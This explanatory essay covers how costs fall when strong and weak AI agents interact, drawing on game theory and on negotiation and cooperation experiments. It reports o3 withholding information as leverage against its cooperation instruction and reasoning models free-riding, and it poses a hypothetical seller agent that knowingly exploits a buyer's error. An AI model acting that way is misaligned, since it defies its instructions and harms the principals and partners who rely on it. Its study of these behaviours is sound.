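# Mixed populations of strong and weak AI agents and who bears the cost of failure

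## What strong and weak agents are, and what counts as failure

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for somebody with considerable autonomy. It takes in information about its surroundings, makes a plan and carries it out in steps, for example by searching a catalogue, writing to another firm's system and paying the bill. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition. Most such agents run on large language models, which differ widely in skill and price, and agents from opposite ends of that range now deal with one another. When a deal goes wrong, the loss may fall on the user of the weak agent, the user of the strong one, or someone who used neither.

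A hypothetical bakery needs 20 sacks of flour and leaves its purchasing to a cheap agent. The agent misreads the stock list, counts the same shortage ten times, and orders 200 sacks at $30 each from a wholesaler whose sales agent runs on a much stronger model. The sales agent confirms at once, and the flour arrives the next morning. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists a version of this mistake among the things manufacturers should expect, along with the storage costs, write-downs and disputes over cancellation that follow.

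The most obvious loser is the bakery, which has paid $5,400 for 180 sacks of flour it cannot use. The bakery is the purchasing agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It may try to get out of the deal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, allows two agents to bind their users to a contract that no human has reviewed. An individual may escape the contract, though, if the system gave no chance to correct an error. If the bakery does get out, the wholesaler pays for the return trip. Other buyers' agents on the same platform may find the flour gone or more expensive, and those buyers' customers may go without bread even though they have never used an AI agent. An insurer may pay if either side holds the right policy. The company that sold the bakery its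 agent will probably pay little, since technology contracts typically exclude indirect losses and often tie the cap on other losses to the subscription fee, according to Clifford Chance's *agentic ai and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026).

### Why agents differ

Sharp and colleagues sort the differences between people's agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether a person can get a working agent, can afford it, and has the skills and language to use it. A model becomes a useful agent only with surrounding software and some expertise, which few providers supply, so access to a good model is not enough. Quality covers an agent's general intelligence, speed, reliability, the tools it can access, and its disposition, meaning habits of behaviour such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. Quantity is how many agents a user can run.

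Price drives much of this. Companies bill for models by the token, a fragment of a word. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The page for *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a small Anthropic model, lists $0.10 and $0.50. The gap is eightyfold, but narrows to sixteenfold for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as the new Haiku, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*. Price is a fair guide to strength only within a generation of models, since the previous Haiku, a year older and weaker, cost ten times as much as its successor.

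Some mixed populations form by accident, when strangers' agents meet in a market, while others are built deliberately. Anthropic recommends Haiku for subtasks that a stronger model has planned and delegated, and reports that Fable can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Using more agents can also partly make up for their being weaker. Sharp and colleagues cite work in which several limited agents beat one more advanced agent, but warn that the benefit of adding agents falls sharply when they are very similar.

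An agent is *strong* if it is more capable than the agents it deals with at the task in hand, and *weak* if it is less capable. The same agent can be strong at one task and weak at another. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini scored higher, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. So if the two worked together in a purchasing department, Fable may well be the weak agent. A group is *mixed* if its agents run on different models and *uniform* if they all run on the same one.

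### Capability and cooperativeness

None of this concerns motives. Sharp and colleagues count disposition as part of an agent's quality, which makes sense for measuring what an agent is worth to its user. For working out who bears a loss, it is better to treat disposition separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also treats cooperative capabilities and cooperative dispositions as separate things that a designer might want to give an agent. An agent can be very capable of cooperating but have little disposition to do so. It can use its skill at understanding and communicating with others to exclude them, and some of that skill is close to skill at coercion, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) concedes about its own research programme.

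In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) make a similar distinction between how much agents want to cooperate and whether they have the means to do so. The means include capability, but also things like reputation systems and communication channels, which even a highly capable agent may lack.

An agent can be too cooperative. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores cooperativeness from −3, an extreme refusal to work with others, to +3, extreme over-cooperation. Scores near zero indicate mild leanings that are easily overridden. A purchasing agent that reveals its principal's top price because the seller asked would score high, but its principal would have good reason to replace it.

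The clearest evidence that the two axes come apart is an experiment by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They put ten copies of one model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two open tasks, each task needed four pieces of information, and other agents mostly held the pieces. Sending a piece cost nothing and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had the same instruction, to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. The experimenters then automated one half of the work at a time. When software made all the requests, any shortfall came from agents not sending what others had asked for, so the result measures cooperation. When software answered all the requests, any shortfall came from agents that asked badly or did not submit finished work, and this measures competence. Four of the eight models illustrate the four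 possible kinds of agent, with scores as a share of perfect play:

| Kind of agent | Model | Cooperation | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and cooperative | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99% | 89% |
| Strong and uncooperative | OpenAI o3 | 15% | 95% |
| Weak and cooperative | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 26% |
| Weak and uncooperative | GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 14% |

These are 2025 models, and every group was uniform, so the table shows that all four kinds exist but not what happens when they are mixed. Yadav and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a model's general rating and its group's output (r = 0.16). I would put less weight on that than on the table, because it rests on only eight models and output again combines the two axes. Perrault and Wilder found that changes in a task's framing and in the suggested role could dramatically alter current models' behaviour, so o3 may not be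 uncooperative in other settings.

When a strong agent meets a weak one, either can be cooperative or uncooperative, which makes four possible pairings. A cooperative strong agent with an uncooperative weak one is only one of them. Small models can also be good partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five production models, most of them small, in a game where a group must jointly pay to avert a disaster, and most paid roughly their fair share. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in contrast, found that stronger models trained in step-by-step reasoning were free-riding.

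### Failure, defection and exploitation

The bakery's agent *failed*, meaning that it could not do its part because of error, misunderstanding or breakdown. An agent *defects* when it could do its part but does not, either because it gains by holding back or because the rules allow it.

Now suppose the wholesaler's agent had compared the order with the bakery's past purchases, marked it as a probable mistake and confirmed it anyway to make the sale. That would be *exploitation*, which means gaining at another's expense by using their weakness or willingness to cooperate. If the agent never made the comparison, the wholesaler has still profited from the error, but only by luck. Most worry about exploitation concerns weak agents, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less well-equipped agents lose predictably in negotiations. But a strong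 agent can also be exploited through its willingness to cooperate, for example if it always delivers before payment and a weak agent never pays.

Failure and defection can look the same from the outside. When o3 did not send a piece of information, it might have refused or lost track, so Yadav and colleagues read the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes ("Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip") and in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, although the environment had no market and nothing to bargain for. They acknowledge that a model may use its notes to rationalise a choice it has already made, but the notes and o3's near-perfect competence score together make defection the more likely explanation.

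The difference matters in practice because the remedies differ. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled the output of o3's groups and raised that of Gemini-2.5-Flash by about 10%. A short written procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) helped Gemini-2.5-Flash about twice as much as the bonus did. But the procedure also raised o3's output by 83%, so some of what looks like unwillingness may be vagueness about what cooperation requires.

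### Transfers and net losses

A failure can move value from one party to another or destroy it. If each sack costs the wholesaler $20 to supply and the bakery's surplus flour spoils, the bakery loses $5,400 and the wholesaler gains $1,800, its margin on 180 extra sacks. That $1,800 is a *transfer*, because one side gained what the other lost. The other $3,600 is a *net loss*, because it was spent on milling and hauling flour that nobody will bake with. A court or a refund policy can reverse the transfer, but it can only decide who pays for the net loss.

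Two standard games illustrate the same distinction with exact numbers. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 2 points and the victim loses 3, so 2 points are transferred and 1 is lost. When both defect, their combined score falls by 4 and neither player gains.

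Actual models often don't follow this logic. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which two older models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 played exploitatively unless its opponent always cooperated. Yadav and colleagues' setting is milder than a prisoner's dilemma because an agent gained nothing by withholding information.

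The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players has an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r and the players share it equally, whatever each put in:

payoff = endowment − contribution + (r/N) × total contributions

With four players, an endowment of 10 and r = 2, each contributed unit produces 2 units for the group but returns only half a unit to the contributor. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each player gets 20. If one player keeps its 10, the other three contribute 30 in total, the pot doubles to 60, and each player's share is 15. The three contributors end with 15 each and the fourth player with 25. The fourth player is a *free-rider*, meaning it enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 5, the other three lose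 5 each, and the group's total falls from 80 to 70.

Now suppose the fourth agent tries to contribute but sends its 10 to a dead account. The pot is again 60 and the contributors again get 15 each, but the fourth agent also gets only 15, so the group's total payoff falls to 60. The failure reduces the total by twice as much as the free-riding did, and no one gains from it. The three contributors can't distinguish the two cases from their own payoffs, so any scheme that punishes on the basis of those payoffs alone will punish a failed attempt to contribute as heavily as free-riding.

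Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent risks by the agents' goals: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, when agents cooperate where they should compete. Losses between strong and weak agents fall mostly under conflict, though some don't fit, because the report counts an outcome as conflict only if another outcome would have been better for someone and worse for no one. When a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0, the outcome doesn't qualify, because any other would leave the defector with less. The report covers plain incompetence separately, among its risk factors. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

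## How the structure of a task decides whose failure hurts whom

Suppose the bakery replaces its careless purchasing agent with three new ones, two strong and one weak. If all three search wholesalers' catalogues for cheaper flour, the weak agent covers fewer pages and the bakery misses a few offers. If each negotiates with a different wholesaler and the bakery takes the lowest quote, a poor quote from the weak agent costs the bakery nothing. But if all three hold the password to the bakery's bank account, a fraudster needs to fool only the weak one. The same weakness has different effects because the agents' contributions combine differently in each task.

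The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these structures in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied them to computer systems. The table below gives the three formulas, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the agents' efforts and F is the result. The last two columns show what happens when the third agent's effort drops from 9 to 2.

| Structure | Formula | Agent example | Efforts 9, 9, 9 | Efforts 9, 9, 2 |
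|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Searching catalogues | 27 | 20 |
| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | Guarding a shared password | 9 | 2 |
| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | Collecting rival quotes | 9 | 9 |

Real systems usually mix these, as Varian notes, but some come close to an extreme. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a team of agents that operates Android phones. When the experimenters gave a small, cheap model just one central role, called the Cortex, success fell by 69.4 points to 10.0%. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), on the other hand, giving a smaller model the least important role in a team changed average success by only a few points and cut token use by 14–25%. (One very small substitute produced almost no useful actions, so there is a limit to how weak even an unimportant agent can be.)

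A weak agent may be useful in a best-shot task. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), adding a weaker model to a pool of candidate answers seemed to help, perhaps because the best answer stood out more. The result was exploratory, and it depends on a judge good enough not to pick the weakest candidate. Without such a judge, the best answer no longer decides the group's result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

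### Who does the work

So far the efforts have been given. In practice a principal chooses how many checks its agent runs, and the choice depends on what everyone else is doing. In Varian's model, agent i's payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where P(F) is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to the agent, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. Extra effort raises P by less and less, so an agent working alone stops when the next unit would cost more than it adds. An agent with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, stops later.

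Suppose two agents share a stock database that is worth $100 to each of their principals if it works. The database is certain to fail if nobody checks it, and each round of checks halves the chance of failure. The first round is therefore worth $50 to each principal, the second $25, and the next four $12.50, $6.25, $3.13 and $1.56. A round costs the strong agent $2 and the weak agent $10. Working alone, the strong agent would do five rounds and the weak agent three.

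If the rounds add up, the strong agent does all five and the weak agent does none. This is the only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own effort. If the weak agent did three rounds, the strong agent would add two more to reach five, but then the weak agent's last round would be worth only $3.13 to it and cost $10. It would cut back, the strong agent would fill the gap, and so on until the weak agent did nothing. The database works 96.9% of the time. The strong agent's principal nets $86.88 and the weak agent's principal nets $96.88, so the principal whose agent is better at checking ends up $10 worse off.

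Now suppose each agent checks a different half of the database, and the database is only as reliable as the half with fewer checks. The weak agent still stops at three rounds. The strong agent stops there too, because a fourth round by it alone wouldn't raise reliability. Reliability falls to 87.5%, and the strong agent's principal nets $81.50 while the weak agent's nets $57.50. A fourth round by both agents would be worth $12.50 in total and cost $12, but the weak agent won't do it unless the strong agent's principal pays part of its cost.

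Three rounds each is the best of several equilibria here. Doing nothing is another, because it is each agent's best reply if it expects the other to do nothing. Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely one, since both agents prefer it, but people often don't get there. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a version for ten language models, in which each picks an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. If all ten pick 10, each gets 10. If one picks 2 instead, it gets 2 and the other nine get −6 each. Human players of this game typically drift down to an effort of about 3 or 4 within ten rounds. A player who slacks while the others work hard earns less too, so low effort in a weakest-link task is more likely to mean that an agent can't do better or doesn't trust the others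 to than that it is greedy.

For best shots, Varian says that the outcome is the same as for total effort, where the agent with the highest ratio does everything. The database example also has a second equilibrium, in which the weak agent does all the work. Suppose that only the more thorough of the two agents' checks counts. If the weak agent does three rounds, the strong agent nets $87.50 by doing nothing and only $86.88 by doing five rounds itself, so it stays idle. When the strong agent is idle, the weak agent does best with three rounds. This equilibrium disappears if the gap in costs is wide enough. If each round cost the strong agent $1, it would prefer to do six rounds itself and net $92.44.

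The order of moves can have the same effect. If the rounds add up again but the strong agent goes first, it can visibly do nothing and leave the weak agent to do its three rounds. This gains the strong agent's principal 62 cents, costs the weak agent's principal more than $39, and lowers reliability from 96.9% to 87.5%. Varian proves that taking turns never makes a total-effort system more reliable than moving at the same time, and recommends letting the agent with the lower ratio go first. The strong agent then has to do all the work, but the database is more reliable than when the strong agent goes first.

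Experiments broadly support the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in sequence and found, as predicted, that free-riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games.

An agent's ratio also depends on how much its principal stands to lose, so the agent with the highest ratio isn't always the strongest. If the weak agent's principal stands to lose $1,000 rather than $100, the weak agent will do six rounds of a total-effort task for $60. The strong agent will do none, although it could have done them for $12. Varian calls this the "wrong" agent doing the work. In the weakest-link version, the strong agent would now be the weak link, since it stops at five rounds.

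Varian shows that drawing more agents from a varied population makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include one with very low costs. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include one with very high costs. When all the agents are identical, adding more does not change the weakest-link system's reliability, so in this model the harm comes entirely from the differences between agents. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that a system with more backups can also be less reliable because each person leaves the work to the others.

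### The great and the small

The strong agent that does all five rounds is an example of what the economist Mancur Olson in 1965 called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Olson's great members are those with the most to gain from a shared good, who aren't necessarily the most capable. In a small group, the member with the most to gain provides as much of the good as is worthwhile for itself. The others can use all of it, and none of them values an additional unit enough to provide one. The main provider could threaten to stop, but the threat isn't very credible because it would suffer the most if it did.

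"Exploitation" is a strong word for this. The small members free-ride, but the large member is still better off providing everything than having nothing, and the small members may not have done anything to cause the situation.

The game of *boxed pigs* shows why a weak player may have no better choice. A large pig and a small pig share a pen with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. Pressing the lever releases 10 units of food but costs the pig that presses it 2 units of energy, and the other pig gets to the food first. If the small pig arrives first it eats 4 units and leaves 6. If the large pig arrives first it eats 9 and leaves 1. If they both press and arrive together, the small pig gets 3 and the large one 7. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Dominated Strategies & Iterative Removal*, give these payoffs, with the small pig's first:

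| | Large pig presses | Large pig waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pig presses** | 1, 5 | −1, 9 |
| **Small pig waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

The small pig does better by waiting, whether the large pig presses (4 rather than 1) or waits (0 rather than −1). Once the large pig has learned this, it presses, because pressing gets it 4 and waiting gets it 0. They end up with 4 each, although only the large pig has done any work.

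Real pigs behave much like this. Jackson and colleagues report a 1979 experiment in which, after ten tests, large pigs on their own pressed the lever 75 times in 15 minutes and small pigs on their own pressed it 70 times. When they were together, the large pigs pressed 105 times and the small ones 5. The small pigs were clearly able to press, and willing to when they could keep the food, but they were bad at holding on to it when large pigs were present. Someone who watched only the shared pen would have mistaken their defection for failure.

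Olson's claim fails in several situations. In a weakest-link task, the strong agents can't do the weak agents' share, so everyone is limited to the level the weakest will accept. A small member may end up bearing a large member's share of the burden if the small member has a very large stake or unusually low costs, or if the large member has managed to commit to doing nothing. In a large group, there may be no member with a big enough stake to pay for the shared benefit alone. If a fraud-detection service costs $300 and would save each of 100 bakeries $50, it is worth $5,000 in total, but no bakery will buy it alone.

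The claim also assumes that agents act to increase their own payoffs. But o3's withholding of information suggests that a strong model may not make up for weaker agents in its group, even when doing so would increase its own payoff.

### When reliabilities multiply

In a weakest-link task only the worst agent counts. In many chains of work every agent counts, because a mistake at any step can ruin the product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model of this after the part that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger, one component among thousands. He gives each worker a skill q, the share of the product's value that survives on average when that worker does the task. With n tasks, and leaving out capital,

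expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. For agents that either succeed or ruin the job, the product of the q's is simply the chance that the whole job succeeds.

If four agents each succeed 99% of the time, all four succeed together 96.1% of the time. If one of them succeeds only 90% of the time, that falls to 87.3%, so raising that agent to 99% adds 8.7 points. If its three partners were also at 90%, the same improvement would add only 6.6 points, because the partners would fail on more of the jobs that it now gets right.

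Strong agents therefore gain more from improving a weak partner than other weak agents would. If a finished job is worth $1,000, the improvement is worth $87 a job to the team whose other members are strong and $66 to the team whose other members are weak.

But the strong team would gain the same $87 by replacing the weak agent with a strong one, and it can outbid any weak team for the replacement. Kremer shows that workers in a competitive market therefore end up on teams with others of similar skill. In his model, pay also rises steeply with skill. An agent at 0.99 is 10% more reliable than one at 0.90, but it would earn 46% more in a chain of four tasks and 159% more in a chain of ten.

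Sorting agents into teams by reliability raises total output slightly. Suppose four agents that succeed 99% of the time and four that succeed 90% of the time form two teams of four, and a team succeeds only if all its members do. If each team has two of each kind, both teams succeed 79.4% of the time. If the strong agents form their own team, it succeeds 96.1% of the time, and the weak agents' team succeeds 65.6% of the time. The strong agents gain 16.7 points, but 13.8 of those are a transfer from the weak agents and only 2.9 are new output. Whether the strong agents leave or stay to help depends on whether it takes more resources to improve a weak agent or to find another strong one.

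A weak agent should be kept out of a chain of strong ones, but Kremer notes that when two agents do the same task and one is only a backup, it's best to pair the most skilled with the least skilled. Suppose two agents succeed 99% of the time, two succeed 90% of the time, and a pair fails only when both its members fail. Over 10,000 jobs per pair, pairing strong with strong and weak with weak produces 101 failures, 100 of them in the weak pair. Mixed pairs fail 10 times each, or 20 times in total.

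An agent's position in a chain also matters. Kremer shows that if workers can spot a spoiled item before doing more work on it, the most skilled should come last, where a mistake wastes the most work. Suppose 100 items go through two stages and the second costs $10 per item. If the agent with a 0.90 success rate goes first, an average of 90 items reach the second stage, which costs $900. If the 0.99 agent goes first, 99 items reach it, at a cost of $990. Both orders finish about 89 items on average, so putting the weaker agent first saves $90.

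Improving a weak agent may also bring little benefit until the agents handling adjacent steps are good enough. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that can hand AI a whole run of adjacent steps. In the model, making AI better at one step helps only once quality passes a threshold, and the gain depends on whether the neighbouring steps can be handed over in the same run.

### What the models leave out

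Varian's agents know each other's costs and stakes, so the strong agent knows it must step in. Agents that have just met may both wait for the other, or both do the work. Kremer drops the assumption of full knowledge in part of his paper, where employers see only a noisy test score and estimate a worker's skill partly from that score and partly from the population average. They give the average more weight when the test is noisier. By the same logic, a strong agent in a market full of weak ones will look mediocre and have trouble finding strong partners. Kremer also shows that workers invest too little in skill when it is measured this way, because some of the benefit goes to whoever works with them.

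Even a good measure of how an agent performs alone can be a poor guide to how it performs in a pipeline. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that agents often failed at stages they had handled reliably in isolation. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) compared two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on 40 office workflows with a total of 120 subtasks. The larger model passed 56.7% of the subtasks and the smaller 52.5%. At three subtasks per workflow, multiplying these rates predicts that the larger model will complete about 18% of workflows and the smaller about 14%. Instead, the larger completed 15.0% and the smaller 22.5%. The gap is only six workflows against nine and could be chance, but another plausible cause is that the larger model tended to confuse its own job with the next agent's at the final step.

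The multiplication also assumes that failures are independent, but language models' failures usually aren't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models, but newer ones may be no more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which is why voting helped so little.

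When agents tend to fail on the same jobs, backups help less but chains succeed more often. If two agents that each succeed 90% of the time always fail on the same jobs, using one as a backup for the other leaves the success rate at 90%, rather than the 99% they would reach if their failures were independent. A chain of four such agents also succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 65.6% if their failures were independent. A group of similar models may therefore do better in a chain than Kremer's formula predicts, but much worse than expected as backups for one another.

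Olson's claim holds in Varian's model partly because membership is fixed, so the strong agent can't leave the weak one behind. If the strong agent's principal could get more than $86.88 elsewhere, it could credibly threaten to leave, which would cut the payoff of the weak agent's principal from $96.88 to $57.50. Kremer's workers can change teams, but he assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good one at a task. That assumption may not hold for AI agents, which are cheap to copy and run again. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 99% of the time, as often as the strong agent, if it got a second, independent attempt after every failure and something reliably caught the first failure. With an eightyfold gap in price, the second attempt would cost almost nothing compared with running the strong agent. But the two attempts may not be independent. *Correlated Errors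 in Large Language Models* found that models with the same developer or base architecture share more of their errors, and two runs of the same model have both in common.

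## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

When a bakery's agent negotiates the price of flour with a wholesaler's stronger agent, the stronger agent has no reason to make up for the weaker one's mistakes. The bakery and the wholesaler both gain from a deal, but every extra dollar in the price goes from the bakery to the wholesaler.

Suppose a sack costs the wholesaler $20 to supply and is worth $36 to the bakery. These are their *reservation prices*, the lowest price a seller should accept and the highest a buyer should pay. The $16 difference is the *surplus*. At a price of $28 each side gains $8, while at $34 the bakery gains $2 and the wholesaler $14. If the agents fail to agree, neither side gains anything. Each agent usually knows only its own principal's limit, so neither knows how large the surplus is or whether there is one.

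### How a capability gap becomes a money gap

A weak agent can lose money with its first offer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models negotiated 15,000 times, with every model playing buyer and seller against every model. When selling, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps until the buyer accepted. Starting high lets a seller find out what each buyer will pay. For example, a seller that starts at $35 and comes down slowly may get $33 from one bakery and $24 from a poorer bakery whose limit is $25. A seller that starts at $25 gets at most $25 from either.

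The model with the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals, even though it bargained hard. The most accommodating model, which conceded quickly, got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals, likely because a buyer that rushes to its limit has nothing left to offer while the seller is still waiting for another concession. The strong models did about equally well on cheap and expensive items. Weaker ones did well only when the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to leave room for their mistakes, which makes them a poor fit for businesses with thin margins.

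An agent can be warm in tone and still refuse to move on price. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes in MIT's international negotiation competition.

An agent can also reveal its limit. If the wholesaler's agent learns that the bakery would pay up to $36, it can ask for $35 and wait. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that a procurement agent's message can also shift the bargaining by revealing low stock or a looming deadline. The agent's owner can't just withhold such facts from it, because it needs them to negotiate. *Loyal Agents* (2026) analyses two leaks in which an agent made a legitimate request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A bakery's agent reveals little by writing "please deliver by Thursday", but adding "because we have one day's flour left" probably raises the price.

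The more expensive mistakes appear in Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, who had nine models, all old by now, bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found four ways to lose money:

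- Some buyers broke their budgets, and some sellers sold below cost.
- Some buyers offered more than the retail price.
- Some pairs got stuck in long negotiations and never agreed.
- Buyers with large budgets settled early, and got smaller discounts than buyers with small budgets got on the same products, although all of them had instructions to get the lowest price they could.

Getting good prices did not guarantee high profits. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average, while GPT-3.5 closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 best balanced margins against the number of deals, and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller changed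 it by up to 14.9 points.

Training can make a small model bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. They then trained the models by trial and error against a frontier opponent. This restored the lost deals but reduced the models' share somewhat.

These mistakes have different effects on the total gain. If the bakery pays $34 for a sack instead of $28, the extra $6 is a transfer to the wholesaler. If the agents never agree, the whole $16 is lost. If the bakery's agent exceeds its limit and pays $38, the bakery loses $2 and the wholesaler gains $18, so the total is still $16. But suppose the bakery has plenty of flour and another sack is worth only $15 to it. If its agent pays $28, the bakery loses $13 and the wholesaler gains $8, so together they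 are $5 worse off than if they hadn't traded.

### Real goods and real users

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employee volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and no human could step in.

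Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about five deals per person, counting both purchases and sales.

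The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equal. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
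| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The effects on price are significant, at 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05, but the effects on sales and satisfaction are not. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model mattered about as much for buyers as for sellers.

Two items show how the gap arose. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, several buyers bid it up, and it sold for $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38, with the same buyer and seller in both cases. Strong agents also made elementary mistakes. In one all-Opus market, the agent that wanted the bike, speaking as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request, announced in its advertisement that it had up to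 $100 to spend. The seller's agent made little use of this, asking for $75 and settling for $65.

The price estimates could be too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and Opus agents may have picked better opportunities. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these raw averages don't account for differences in what each kind of pair may have traded. The extra deals are also hard to count as new value, since Opus agents may have closed deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money. Agents may well bargain harder in a market where strangers' firms compete.

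Telling the agent to bargain harder made little difference here. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the effect was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

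Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would get 50%.

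Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so the main result of Project Deal held for different goods, offices and rules. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and much less because of how they traded. An agent that negotiates better but misjudges its user's tastes will be better at getting a book the user doesn't want. The same problem occurred in Project Deal, where an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

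### A larger total and a larger share

In Project Deal, the stronger model closed more deals and got better prices. Closing more deals may create value, while getting better prices only moves it from one party to the other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured these two effects separately in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the demand for the product. A badly chosen quantity reduces the two firms' combined profit, so skill can increase the total here, which it can't do when agents negotiate only the price of a single item.

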